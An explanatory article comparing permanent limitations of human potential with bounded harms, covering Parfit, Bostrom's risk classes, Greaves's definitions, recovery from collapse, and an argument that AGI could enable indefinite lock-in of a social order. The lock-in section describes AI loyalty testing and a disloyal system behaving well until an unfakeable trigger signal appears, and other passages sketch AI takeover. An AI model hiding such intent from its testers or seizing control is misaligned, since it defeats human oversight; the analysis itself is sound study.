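# Permanent limitation of human potential by advanced AI, compared with bounded and temporary harm

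## What is a permanent limitation of human potential?

A permanent limitation of human potential is a loss of good possible futures, large or small, that humanity is very unlikely ever to reverse. "Human potential" here means the range of good futures still open to humanity and its successors, weighted by how likely each is. A bounded harm, by contrast, ends and leaves later generations roughly the choices they would have had without it. A plague or a cruel government can do enormous damage and still count as bounded if later generations can rebuild and choose again.

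Philosophers drew this contrast decades before today's AI systems existed, with nuclear war in mind. AI came into the discussion because it might do either sort of harm. It could help someone carry out an attack that kills a great many people and is then over, or it could give a ruler or a machine control that nobody later manages to break. The arguments usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual work. Alignment means making such a system pursue the aims that its makers or users intend. It would not remove the whole danger, since those aims could be a tyrant's.

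### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He considered each outcome worse than the one before and asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed most people would choose the difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

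A count of the dead supports the common answer. In a world of 8 billion people, the 99 per cent war kills about 7.9 billion, and killing the rest adds only 80 million. Parfit's reason concerns the future. In a passage quoted in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Parfit says the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. He compares this possible history to a day, of which everything so far takes up a fraction of a second (a little under half a second, if civilisation is 5,000 years old). The survivors of the 99 per cent war and their descendants could still have the rest of that history.

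All this depends on the survivors recovering. If the 80 million and their descendants never got beyond subsistence farming before dying out, most of the future that Parfit cared about would be lost, much as if the war had killed everyone. History offers only weak evidence of how likely recovery is. In *The Precipice* (2020), an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, the philosopher Toby Ord points to the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide. Civilisation did not collapse, which is some evidence of resilience, but a loss of one in ten is far smaller than a loss of 99 in a hundred. Whether extinction is bad for anyone is also disputed, since the people it prevents never exist.

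The usual way to compare uncertain outcomes like these is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one per cent chance of saving a thousand lives has the same expected value as saving ten for certain. If the future could be as long as Parfit supposed, even a slight change in the probability of losing it makes a large difference in expected value. This reasoning is one of the main arguments for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main reason, or the main reason, for choosing one action over another. Some philosophers accept the method but resist the conclusion. *High risk, low reward* argues that if the danger stays high century after century, humanity can expect only a short future, so protecting it for one more century is worth much less.

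### Existential risk and existential catastrophe

Parfit treats extinction as the worst outcome. Bostrom widened the category to include disasters that people survive. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he similarly defined it as a risk of the premature extinction of such life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

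Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, explains the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". In those futures, there might be no humans, humans without civilisation, or an intact civilisation stuck in a terrible form. Ord's formal definition, reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, is that an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk is a risk that threatens such destruction.

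Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. He also leaves out the word "permanent", but Greaves notes that his discussion makes clear he means it. She has some sympathy with readers who find "existential" an odd word for disasters in which everyone continues to exist.

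In discussions of AI, "humanity" can mean more than the human species. Bostrom uses it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life of any species, and he would not count it as a loss in itself if our descendants changed so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*. Ord refers to humanity or its "rightful heirs", and allows in the interview that these might be digital beings. Under either definition, machines replacing people would not automatically be a catastrophe. It would depend on whether the machines, or whatever they later create, can have worthwhile lives.

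Under Bostrom's definition, a loss short of extinction is an existential catastrophe only if it is both permanent and drastic. A permanent limitation, as the term is used here, only has to be permanent. Every existential catastrophe is therefore a permanent limitation, with extinction the most complete one. A small loss that nobody can ever repair is also a permanent limitation, but it is not an existential catastrophe. People disagree about how unlikely a reversal must be before a loss counts as permanent.

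### Bostrom's four classes

In 2013 Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, three of which leave survivors. He noted that most discussion until then had dealt only with extinction. Some work still focuses on extinction. For example, *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review that adopts his definition, describes the dystopian scenarios as "more esoteric". Bostrom defines the classes in terms of technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

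The class of human extinction covers cases in which humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity. In Bostrom's 2002 example involving AI, programmers give a superintelligence a badly chosen goal and ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked the question.

In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. It may collapse and fail to recover, stop advancing, or collapse repeatedly. Bostrom imagined a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world, then uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect its government from revolt. He compared the result to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel whose citizens are mostly content. AI that could monitor every camera and read every message would be an obvious tool for such a government.

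Flawed realisation is the case where humanity does reach maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Bostrom uses "dismally" to mean that only a small part of the possible value can come about, and "irremediably" to mean that nobody can feasibly put this right later. In his AI example, machines with no conscious experience replace biological intelligence, so the future might be very rich and capable but have nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. A milder version has plenty of conscious minds that are far less happy than they could have been. In another version, which Bostrom described in 2002, a small group controls the first superintelligence and gives it goals that reflect only the group's own peculiar values.

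Subsequent ruination occurs when a civilisation reaches maturity in good order but later loses its prospects. Bostrom thought the most likely cause was an encounter with a hostile intelligence from outside, so an example involving AI has to be hypothetical. A civilisation might run well for centuries with the help of sound AI systems, replace them through an avoidable mistake, and lose control to the replacements. If the failure had been inevitable because the original arrangement could not last, Bostrom would classify it as flawed realisation instead. He considered subsequent ruination improbable because a mature civilisation would have colonies beyond any one planet, few dangerous technologies left to discover, and much better foresight than ours.

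Whether humanity is extinct or technologically stuck is a question of fact, but whether a mature civilisation is dismally flawed depends on what one values, as Bostrom acknowledges. Two people could agree on every fact about a future full of machines and still disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened, because one thinks machine minds are worthless and the other thinks they are better than human ones.

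### The grid of scope and severity

Bostrom also placed existential risks on a chart with other misfortunes. The 2013 version has two axes, scope and severity. Scope is the number of people at risk, from one person up to nearly all future generations. "Trans-generational" harms reach many generations, and "pan-generational" ones reach all or almost all of them. Severity is how badly the harm affects the people at risk.

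| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one beetle species | Dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational | Loss of one original Picasso | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risks |

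Permanent limitations are in the bottom row of the table, and harms that are bounded for humanity as a whole are in the rows above it. These bounded harms can be as bad as anything in the right-hand column. The left and middle cells of the bottom row contain losses that last for ever but are not existential catastrophes. For example, nobody will see a burnt painting again, but its loss leaves humanity's prospects otherwise unchanged.

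Bostrom's 2013 chart does not cleanly separate duration from severity. His 2002 chart had three levels of scope and only two of intensity, "endurable" and "terminal", and he classed a ten-year Nazi-style Reich as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from it. In the 2013 chart, a short-lived global tyranny appears under "crushing". His opinion of tyranny had presumably not changed. He had treated the chance of recovery as part of intensity in the older chart, and in the newer one he moved most of it to scope by counting generations. His definition of "crushing" still refers to duration, however, because it includes a "permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life".

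One remedy is to treat time as a separate axis. *A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, separates the number of people a harm reaches from the number of generations it reaches. The test case is ageing, which kills everyone it affects, worldwide, even though the population does not grow old and die.

Another objection concerns terminology. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom defined "existential" too narrowly and so put violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom had tried to forestall this objection, writing that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable, and that a decade of such a Reich could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. But the same paper describes the worst disasters in history as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", which understandably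 offended readers. The objection seems right at least in that the chart classifies harms by kind, and ranking them by importance requires a further argument about how much the future is worth.

### Duration and severity apart

Four imagined cases keep the two properties separate.

Suppose a small group uses AI to design a pathogen, and the outbreak kills 20 million people before a vaccine stops it. This harm is severe but bounded. For each person who dies the loss is final, and some families and towns never recover. But thirty years later, governments still change, research continues, and people have roughly the choices they would have had without the outbreak. Greaves describes a more extreme case, in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century, more than are expected to live after 2200, and tortures them all throughout their lives. They leave no descendants,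 the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. Measured by expected value, the damage could equal that of extinction. Greaves calls the case unrealistic, but uses it to show why one might want the definition of existential catastrophe to require permanence explicitly.

Ordinary technological accidents cause mild and bounded harm. For example, a faulty AI scheduling system might close a country's ports for two weeks. Firms would lose money, but engineers would repair the fault, and a decade later few people would remember it.

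The standard example of a severe and permanent harm is a lasting tyranny. Greaves describes a dictatorship that takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. A resistance forms and hopes to overthrow it within a lifetime, but powerful AI has already made the regime impossible to remove, and only the inner circle knows this. This is a case of lock-in, the point after which an important feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change. The regime's permanence lies in the odds of escape, which the people living under it cannot check, so its first year could look to them just like the first year of a regime that falls after ten.

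The remaining case is permanent but mild, in the sense that life feels comfortable to the people living it. For example, an AI system might enforce a charter that no person or government can amend, in a world where food, medicine and leisure are plentiful, there are no secret police, and most people seldom think about the charter. If the charter only fixes the calendar for ever, humanity has lost hardly anything, and the case belongs near the burnt Picasso. If it forbids settlement beyond the Earth, any change to human biology and any new form of government, it may have closed off most of the good futures there were. The loss of potential would then be drastic, and the charter would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense even though nobody living under it suffers.

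## When does a long setback count as permanent?

The tyranny that nobody can overthrow and the charter that nobody can amend are assumed to be permanent. In real life, if a regime had just taken over the world, people would have to decide how hard to fight it without knowing whether it would last ten years or ten million.

### Judging by results or by expectation

One option Greaves considers is to define an existential catastrophe by its results, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is whatever the world would lose if everyone died painlessly today. Under this definition, a takeover that everybody expected to last forever, but that fell after ten years, was never an existential catastrophe. People facing the takeover could say only that it probably was one. The definition also covers events that nobody would think of as disasters.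 If the small delay from helping a stranger across the road changes which children are later born, and this leads to a permanent tyranny a century later, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but harmless, since nobody could have foreseen it and it gives no one a reason to stop helping people across roads.

Greaves prefers a definition based on expected value, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Let E be the expected value before the event, E₁ the expected value given the event, and E₀ the value if humanity went extinct immediately. The fraction lost is (E − E₁)/(E − E₀). If E is 100, E₀ is 0 and a takeover leaves an expected value of 1, the fraction lost is 99 per cent. She deliberately leaves the threshold for a "large" fraction vague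 and thinks either 50 or 90 per cent would be reasonable. The expected values use the probabilities that the evidence supports, so an event doesn't count as a catastrophe just because it makes someone pessimistic about humanity's prospects.

Bostrom and Ord wrote of lost "potential" instead. Greaves argues against reading this as the value of the best future that is still possible. Strictly speaking, hardly anything ever becomes impossible, because even after extinction an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could put humanity back together. Her more serious objection is a case she calls the dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that people will overthrow it. The best possible future is as good as before, so potential in this sense has not fallen, although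 people have lost 99 per cent of their chance of getting there.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already used a similar case against Bostrom's definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). If the regime's takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out just the kind of event that people should try hardest to avoid. If it does count and people then escape, the supposedly permanent loss was temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord answer that potential comes in degrees, measured by expected value. On this view, the takeover is a catastrophe because it removes most of the expected value, and an escape would be a "eucatastrophe", Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

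Greaves also considers defining potential as how well things would go if humanity always took the best course open to it. This definition leaves out the most worrying cases, such as a lasting dictatorship, which is bad because nobody expects it to take the best course. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is the same as expected value.

### What people know and what lasts

Greaves uses "secret lock-in" to mean a tyranny whose subjects don't know that AI has made it impossible to remove. Suppose the public's evidence supports a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent. If the truth then leaks, the public's estimate of the future's value falls sharply. If a catastrophe is any event that lowers expected value once people update on it, the leak is an existential catastrophe, even though it did no damage.

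Greaves prefers to say that the takeover was the catastrophe and the leak was evidence of it. She therefore replaces ordinary updating with counterfactual imaging, in which an event changes probabilities only through what it would cause, not through what it would reveal. Finding out about the lock-in does not cause it, so under imaging its probability stays at 10 per cent and expected value does not change. Another solution is to use objective chances, of the kind President Kennedy meant when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. The objective chance that the regime will last can be close to 1 even if nobody outside the inner circle suspects it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities, but Greaves leans towards imaging because different sciences describe the world at different levels and it is unclear which level should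 supply the chances.

Judged by expected value alone, the sadist's mass torture before 2200 would also count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves, who calls this case short-lived astronomical suffering, therefore adds the word "permanent" to her definition and explains it in a footnote. In one sense every loss is permanent, since the torture will always have lowered the total value of history from the 2020s onwards. The more useful test counts a loss as permanent if, whichever later date one picks, a large fraction of the value of the future from that date on is missing. Extinction meets this test, but the torture does not, because that large fraction is no longer missing from 2200 on.

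### The ending rate

Hardly any setback is certain to last for ever, so in practice whether one counts as permanent depends on its ending rate, the chance that it ends in each period. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of ever falling is permanent for practical purposes. But a regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling in each decade lasts 1,000 years on average, and its chance of surviving a given number of decades is 0.99 raised to the power of that number.

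| Chance of falling | In power after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in each decade | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% in the first decade, halving every decade after | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% ever | At least 99% | At least 99% | At least 99% |

About forty generations would live and die under a regime that lasted 1,000 years, but 1,000 years is only a millionth of the billion years that Parfit thought the Earth would stay habitable.

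The middle row of the table describes a regime that gets better at defending itself. It could fall in any decade, but the chance shrinks so fast from one decade to the next that the chance of its ever falling is only about 2 per cent. A regime can therefore be effectively permanent without ever being invulnerable, if its chance of falling drops quickly enough.

People living under the regime would find it hard to tell whether it was permanent. Suppose they initially consider two possibilities equally likely: the regime will never fall, or it has a 1 per cent chance of falling each decade. If it survives for a century, the probability that it will never fall rises only from 50 to about 53 per cent. After 1,000 years, it is about 73 per cent.

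How a regime ends also matters. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a world government that uses mass surveillance to prevent revolt and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins harvests for decades and kills everyone. The regime ends without anyone escaping it, and they place the existential catastrophe at the takeover. Permanence therefore depends on the rate of escape relative to the rate of extinction. If people under a regime have a 1 per cent chance each decade of freeing themselves and a 1 per cent chance of dying out, their chance of ever being free is about half.

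### Recovery from collapse

A war or plague that kills most people is a bounded harm only if the survivors can recover. Besides survival, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires that people keep or can restore enough of civilisation's capacity, and that they keep or can regain meaningful control over their affairs.

Luisa Rodriguez made a detailed case for optimism in a draft written in 2019 and 2020. She later published it with a warning that parts were likely to be wrong. She supposes that survivors go back to hunting and gathering. Farming would probably return, since people in several regions developed it independently after the climate settled at the end of the last glacial period, about 11,700 years ago. Industry is harder to judge because it arose only once. Some historians think that ancient Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrializing, which would make Britain's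 industrial revolution less of an accident. Others think it needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez's best guess is that the right conditions would appear about once in 10,000 years if history ran again.

But survivors would have a head start because they could learn from books and old engines and reuse leftover materials. She expects this to make recovery 3 to 90 times faster than the original rise of industry, taking 100 to 3,700 years in her optimistic case and 1,000 to 33,000 in her pessimistic one. She puts the risk of natural extinction at 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. Over a recovery of 100 years, that risk adds up to about 0.01 per cent, and over 33,000 years to just under 4 per cent. This is roughly how she arrives at a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery.

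The calculation assumes that survivors will eventually recover unless something kills them first. If rebuilding took 250,000 years, her rough upper bound for a world that had lost the crucial skills, the same extinction rate would give them a 25 per cent chance of dying out before they finished. Something might also prevent rebuilding altogether, and the usual suggestion is a lack of fuel. Industrial societies have already burned the fossil fuels that were easiest to reach, and a contributor to a discussion of irrecoverable collapse on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that a second industrial civilisation could not start the way the first one did.

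The blog post *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* reports a partial answer from Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation from scratch and supervised Rodriguez's research. Brazil makes charcoal from wood on an industrial scale, and Dartnell takes this as proof that a modern society could get its raw materials without fossil fuels. He is less hopeful about leftover solar panels, which lose about 1 per cent of their output a year and are about as hard to make as computer chips. The Brazilian example shows that charcoal can replace coal in industry, but it is weaker evidence that survivors could get to that point from nothing, because Brazil's charcoal makers have trucks, roads and a working economy.

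Rodriguez has become somewhat more worried about stagnation since writing the draft. Her main reason is that extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to come back down.

Even if civilisation is likely to recover from any one collapse, repeated collapses make it more likely that it will eventually fail to recover. With a 97 per cent chance of recovery each time, the chance of recovering from all ten of ten collapses is about 74 per cent, and it would be lower if each rebuilding used up fuel that the next one needed. In the Forum thread *fruit picking as an existential risk*, one writer concludes from a model of such catastrophes that longtermists should work to prevent them almost as urgently as they work to prevent extinction. A critic replies that this depends on the numbers. That seems right,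 because at Rodriguez's more hopeful figure of 99.99 per cent, the chance of recovering from all ten would still be about 99.9 per cent.

All these estimates leave out the possibility of an opponent. A hostile AI system or an AI-equipped government that survived the collapse could stop people from rebuilding even if they had all the books and charcoal they needed.

### Many smaller harms

Permanent loss might also occur without a single disaster. Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event", the moment humanity failed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an accumulative one alongside it. In the accumulative version, smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

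She sets her example in 2040 and calls it the perfect storm MISTER, an acronym for its components: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake content has made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and few people trust their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

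Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can reach the whole world, but not that the damage would last, since economies and supply chains recovered. Connection might still make recovery harder, because other civilisations carried on when Rome fell, and a global collapse might leave none to rebuild from. But her scenario ends when irreversible collapse has become a real possibility, and she doesn't explain what would keep the survivors from rebuilding, even though whether the harm is permanent depends on the odds of recovery.

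Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios slide towards disaster without any real opposition. He makes the same complaint about gradual disempowerment, the related idea that humans lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles. He argues that these accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening, organise and push back. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who does mention citizens resisting surveillance, though in her account their resistance only leads governments to watch them more closely. Jedlička is right that her scenario makes little allowance for opposition, which would give a society many chances to turn back before it collapsed. But he also expects conflict over AI to cause upheavals of its own, and lists lock-in among the possible social effects, so his argument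 makes the outcome harder to predict but doesn't show that it would be safe.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives more reasons why a society might fail to turn back. He argues that AI could cause several kinds of harm that make one another much worse and together amount to an existential catastrophe. Each harm might be temporary by itself, but each makes the others harder to end. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated cyberattacks or biological attacks could use up a government's resources, as COVID-19 used up the spare capacity of British hospitals. The rich could pay for private protection and so have little reason to fix the problem, and disinformation could prevent everyone else from agreeing on what the problem was.

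Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He sets aside ways AI might help, such as improving cyber defences, so his paper gives little idea of how likely the outcome is.

A harm can build up slowly without being permanent or ending in collapse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" to describe the effects of everyday AI use, which can build up through repetition much as the effects of social media did. The paper presents these effects as a problem that deserves attention alongside existential risk. A society might live with them for decades and then get rid of them.

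### Rule extended by stages

One end point Bales describes is an extreme concentration of power. A few people, companies or states gain an early advantage from AI, use it to gain more, and might then use their power to keep their position. The early stages might not look permanent to anyone, including the people in charge.

Suppose a government takes emergency powers after a wave of AI-assisted attacks. At first it has a 10 per cent chance of falling each year, which gives it an expected duration of about ten years. If it survives to year 10, it completes an AI surveillance system that cuts the yearly chance to 3 per cent. AGI arrives in year 30, and the regime uses it to remove nearly all remaining chance of revolt. The regime has about a 19 per cent chance of lasting until then (0.9 to the power of 10 multiplied by 0.97 to the power of 20). Without the surveillance system, the chance would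 be about 4 per cent. If AGI arrived in year 10 instead, it would be 35 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a regime that seemed temporary could have a substantial chance of becoming permanent. It would only have to last until the next improvement in its defences, even if it never planned to rule forever.

The timing of the catastrophe is less obvious in a case like this. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if people enter a regime with a slight hope of escape, and later lose that hope, there have been two existential catastrophes, because each event removed most of the remaining expected value. In the invented example, if nobody foresees AGI, the seizure of power removes little expected value, and almost all the loss comes when AGI arrives. If people do foresee it, part of the loss comes at the start, when the regime has a 19 per cent chance of becoming permanent. Ten years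 later, that chance has risen to 54 per cent, even if the government has treated people no worse than before.

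## Could advanced AI keep a social order in place indefinitely?

A government that took emergency powers might become permanent if AGI removed nearly all the remaining chance of revolt, but it is far from obvious that AGI could do this. Many rulers have wanted to keep their societies unchanged forever, and none has succeeded. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that AGI could make this possible. It examines why states have fallen or changed and whether the same causes would still apply with AGI.

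### Why past regimes ended

Many regimes have fallen to outside rivals. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Rivals can also change a country without invading it. Japan almost completely gave up guns during its long isolation, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

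Rulers also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Both could be right, since a new leader can transform a country's ideology even if most leaders lose power before they reach old age. Sandberg's figure suggests that a dictator who never aged would still need some way to prevent coups.

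Some regimes fall because people they depend on, such as the army, overthrow them or stand aside while others do. Other regimes fall even though their supporters resist. AGI could prevent the first kind of overthrow by replacing soldiers and officials with loyal machines, and the second by giving the regime a large enough advantage in force to defeat its opponents.

Beliefs drift too, as each generation replaces the last and new technology changes how people live. Farming brought people into larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Holden Karnofsky lists similar causes of change in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He adds that governments have never been able to monitor most of what happens in their countries, that natural events disrupt them, and that many of them want society to improve. He thinks technology could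 greatly weaken all of these causes, but he is much less sure that it would end competition between societies.

### Storing a goal without loss

An order can last only if there is a reliable record of what it is supposed to preserve. Writing is a poor way to keep one. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by modern technology, and they did not record enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would have said.

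Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead. One possibility is a whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain detailed enough to answer as that person would. Another is an AGI that has discussed the goal at length with the founders, including how it applies to awkward cases. The goal could be almost anything, such as making decisions democratically, banning certain weapons, or always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted.

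Computers can avoid the mistakes that build up when people copy manuscripts. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any that disagree with the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong between checks, a majority of three copies goes wrong about 3 times in 10,000, a majority of five about once in 100,000, and a majority of eleven less than once in a billion. More efficient error-correcting codes need much less extra storage. Computers can protect calculations in the same way, by repeating each part on different hardware and passing on the most common answer. For a calculation with w steps, the total work grows in proportion to w log w, which is manageable even when w is enormous.

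These methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteor could destroy every copy in a building at once. The institution would therefore have to keep copies all over the world and replace any it lost. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then wipe out the goal. This part of the argument is hard to fault, since it relies mostly on well-understood engineering.

### Carrying the goal out faithfully

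Preserving an institution's goal perfectly achieves nothing if its staff ignore it. Human officials always want other things as well, such as safety and status. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could replace them with AGI systems. Designers could build these systems to pursue the institution's goal more single-mindedly, test them in simulated crises and perhaps inspect their internal workings.

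Lock-in requires a solution to the alignment problem, which they admit nobody has yet. They argue that it needs only an easier version of that solution. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban unaligned competitors, so its own systems could be slow and expensive. The systems also wouldn't have to share their founders' values exactly. A group might prefer to hand power once to a machine that mostly shared its views than to pass it down a long line of human heirs.

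Even a well-aligned AI's values might change as it learns. Error correction wouldn't rule this out, because it only ensures that a computer runs its program correctly. Humans don't seem to keep their values separate from the rest of their thinking, and if AGI systems are similar, new facts and experiences could alter their values.

The main remedy is to go back to the original version. In a hard case, the institution starts a fresh copy of the stored mind, gives it only the facts it needs and follows its ruling. Since the choice of facts could affect the ruling, the institution briefs several copies differently and has them discuss the case. It resets ordinary workers to a tested state as often as possible. Workers in jobs such as research must go longer between resets, so copies that have spent less time on the problem check every new design. Many copies with slightly different histories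 can also vote, which removes drift that is effectively random.

The institution would also keep testing its systems for loyalty. A disloyal system might behave well until it saw a signal that its testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever such a signal appears, and using transparency tools to look directly for disloyal intentions. They are uncertain how well people will be able to interpret future systems, but they think it more likely than not that an institution willing to sacrifice a lot for transparency could eventually get it.

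If an argument kept leading copies astray, the institution could forbid them to consider it. At the extreme, it could halt all philosophy and technological progress so that no new kinds of dilemma arose. If the systems were conscious, resetting and testing them might be very cruel. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem but set it aside, partly because unscrupulous founders might go ahead anyway.

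### Preventing disruption

The institution must also survive attacks and disasters. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. Machines would do all the essential work, so people could not bring the institution down by going on strike. They would have to do something actively harmful, but the institution could have enough loyal AGI systems to watch everyone.

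Constant surveillance would be expensive at first. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. At that price, using that much computing power to monitor each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If that continued, the cost would fall to $700 billion a year within about 12 to 39 years. Today's hardware is approaching physical limits, which might slow the decline, but AGI could speed up research and make the world much richer.

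Less surveillance might be enough, because the institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for unsettled parts of space. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single worldwide hack. They also point out that people under such an institution wouldn't necessarily be powerless, since it could make revolution impossible and still let them change the system by voting.

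Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. A machine civilisation should do much better, because it would not catch diseases and could use nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked the sun. In one or two billion years the ageing sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life, but by then the institution could have spread to a few other solar systems.

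### Feasible, but how likely?

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an order is feasible but do not claim that it is likely. They assume that AGI exists, that its makers can align it well enough, and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Under those conditions, they argue, the institution could pursue its goal for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions.

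They consider the arguments about storage and outside disruption solid. They are less certain about faithful execution, because they cannot rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate completely. Over billions of years, the likeliest threat is an alien civilisation, which could be more powerful than the institution when the two met. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, but their lower bound on the probability of feasibility is only 20 per cent. Usable energy would eventually run out.

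Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they could not change later, but they also give a reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that it cannot leave, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. With a chance of 0.1 per cent a year, it has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society opposed to lock-in has to keep resisting it, while a society in favour might need only a few years to achieve it.

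This argument is persuasive only if the chance stays above some minimum. A society could bring the chance close to zero by banning the necessary machines and enforcing the ban well. But the ban would have to last, so some minimal form of lock-in may be needed to prevent the worse kinds.

### MacAskill's wider case

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, answers the objection that our effects on the far future will "wash out" unless we go extinct. MacAskill accepts the argument that AGI-based institutions could last indefinitely. For example, a dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. The power could later reload the original AGI to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of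 the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means.

He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas a ruler might be free to change course but never do so. An effect counts as persistently path-dependent if it could easily have gone otherwise, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and makes a predictable difference to how good the future is.

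MacAskill adds several ways this might happen. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. A regime that could design its citizens to approve of it would not need secret police. Even without a dictator, parents might design children to share the moral views of the time, which would hinder moral progress if that progress depends on new generations thinking differently. People might also alter their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable.

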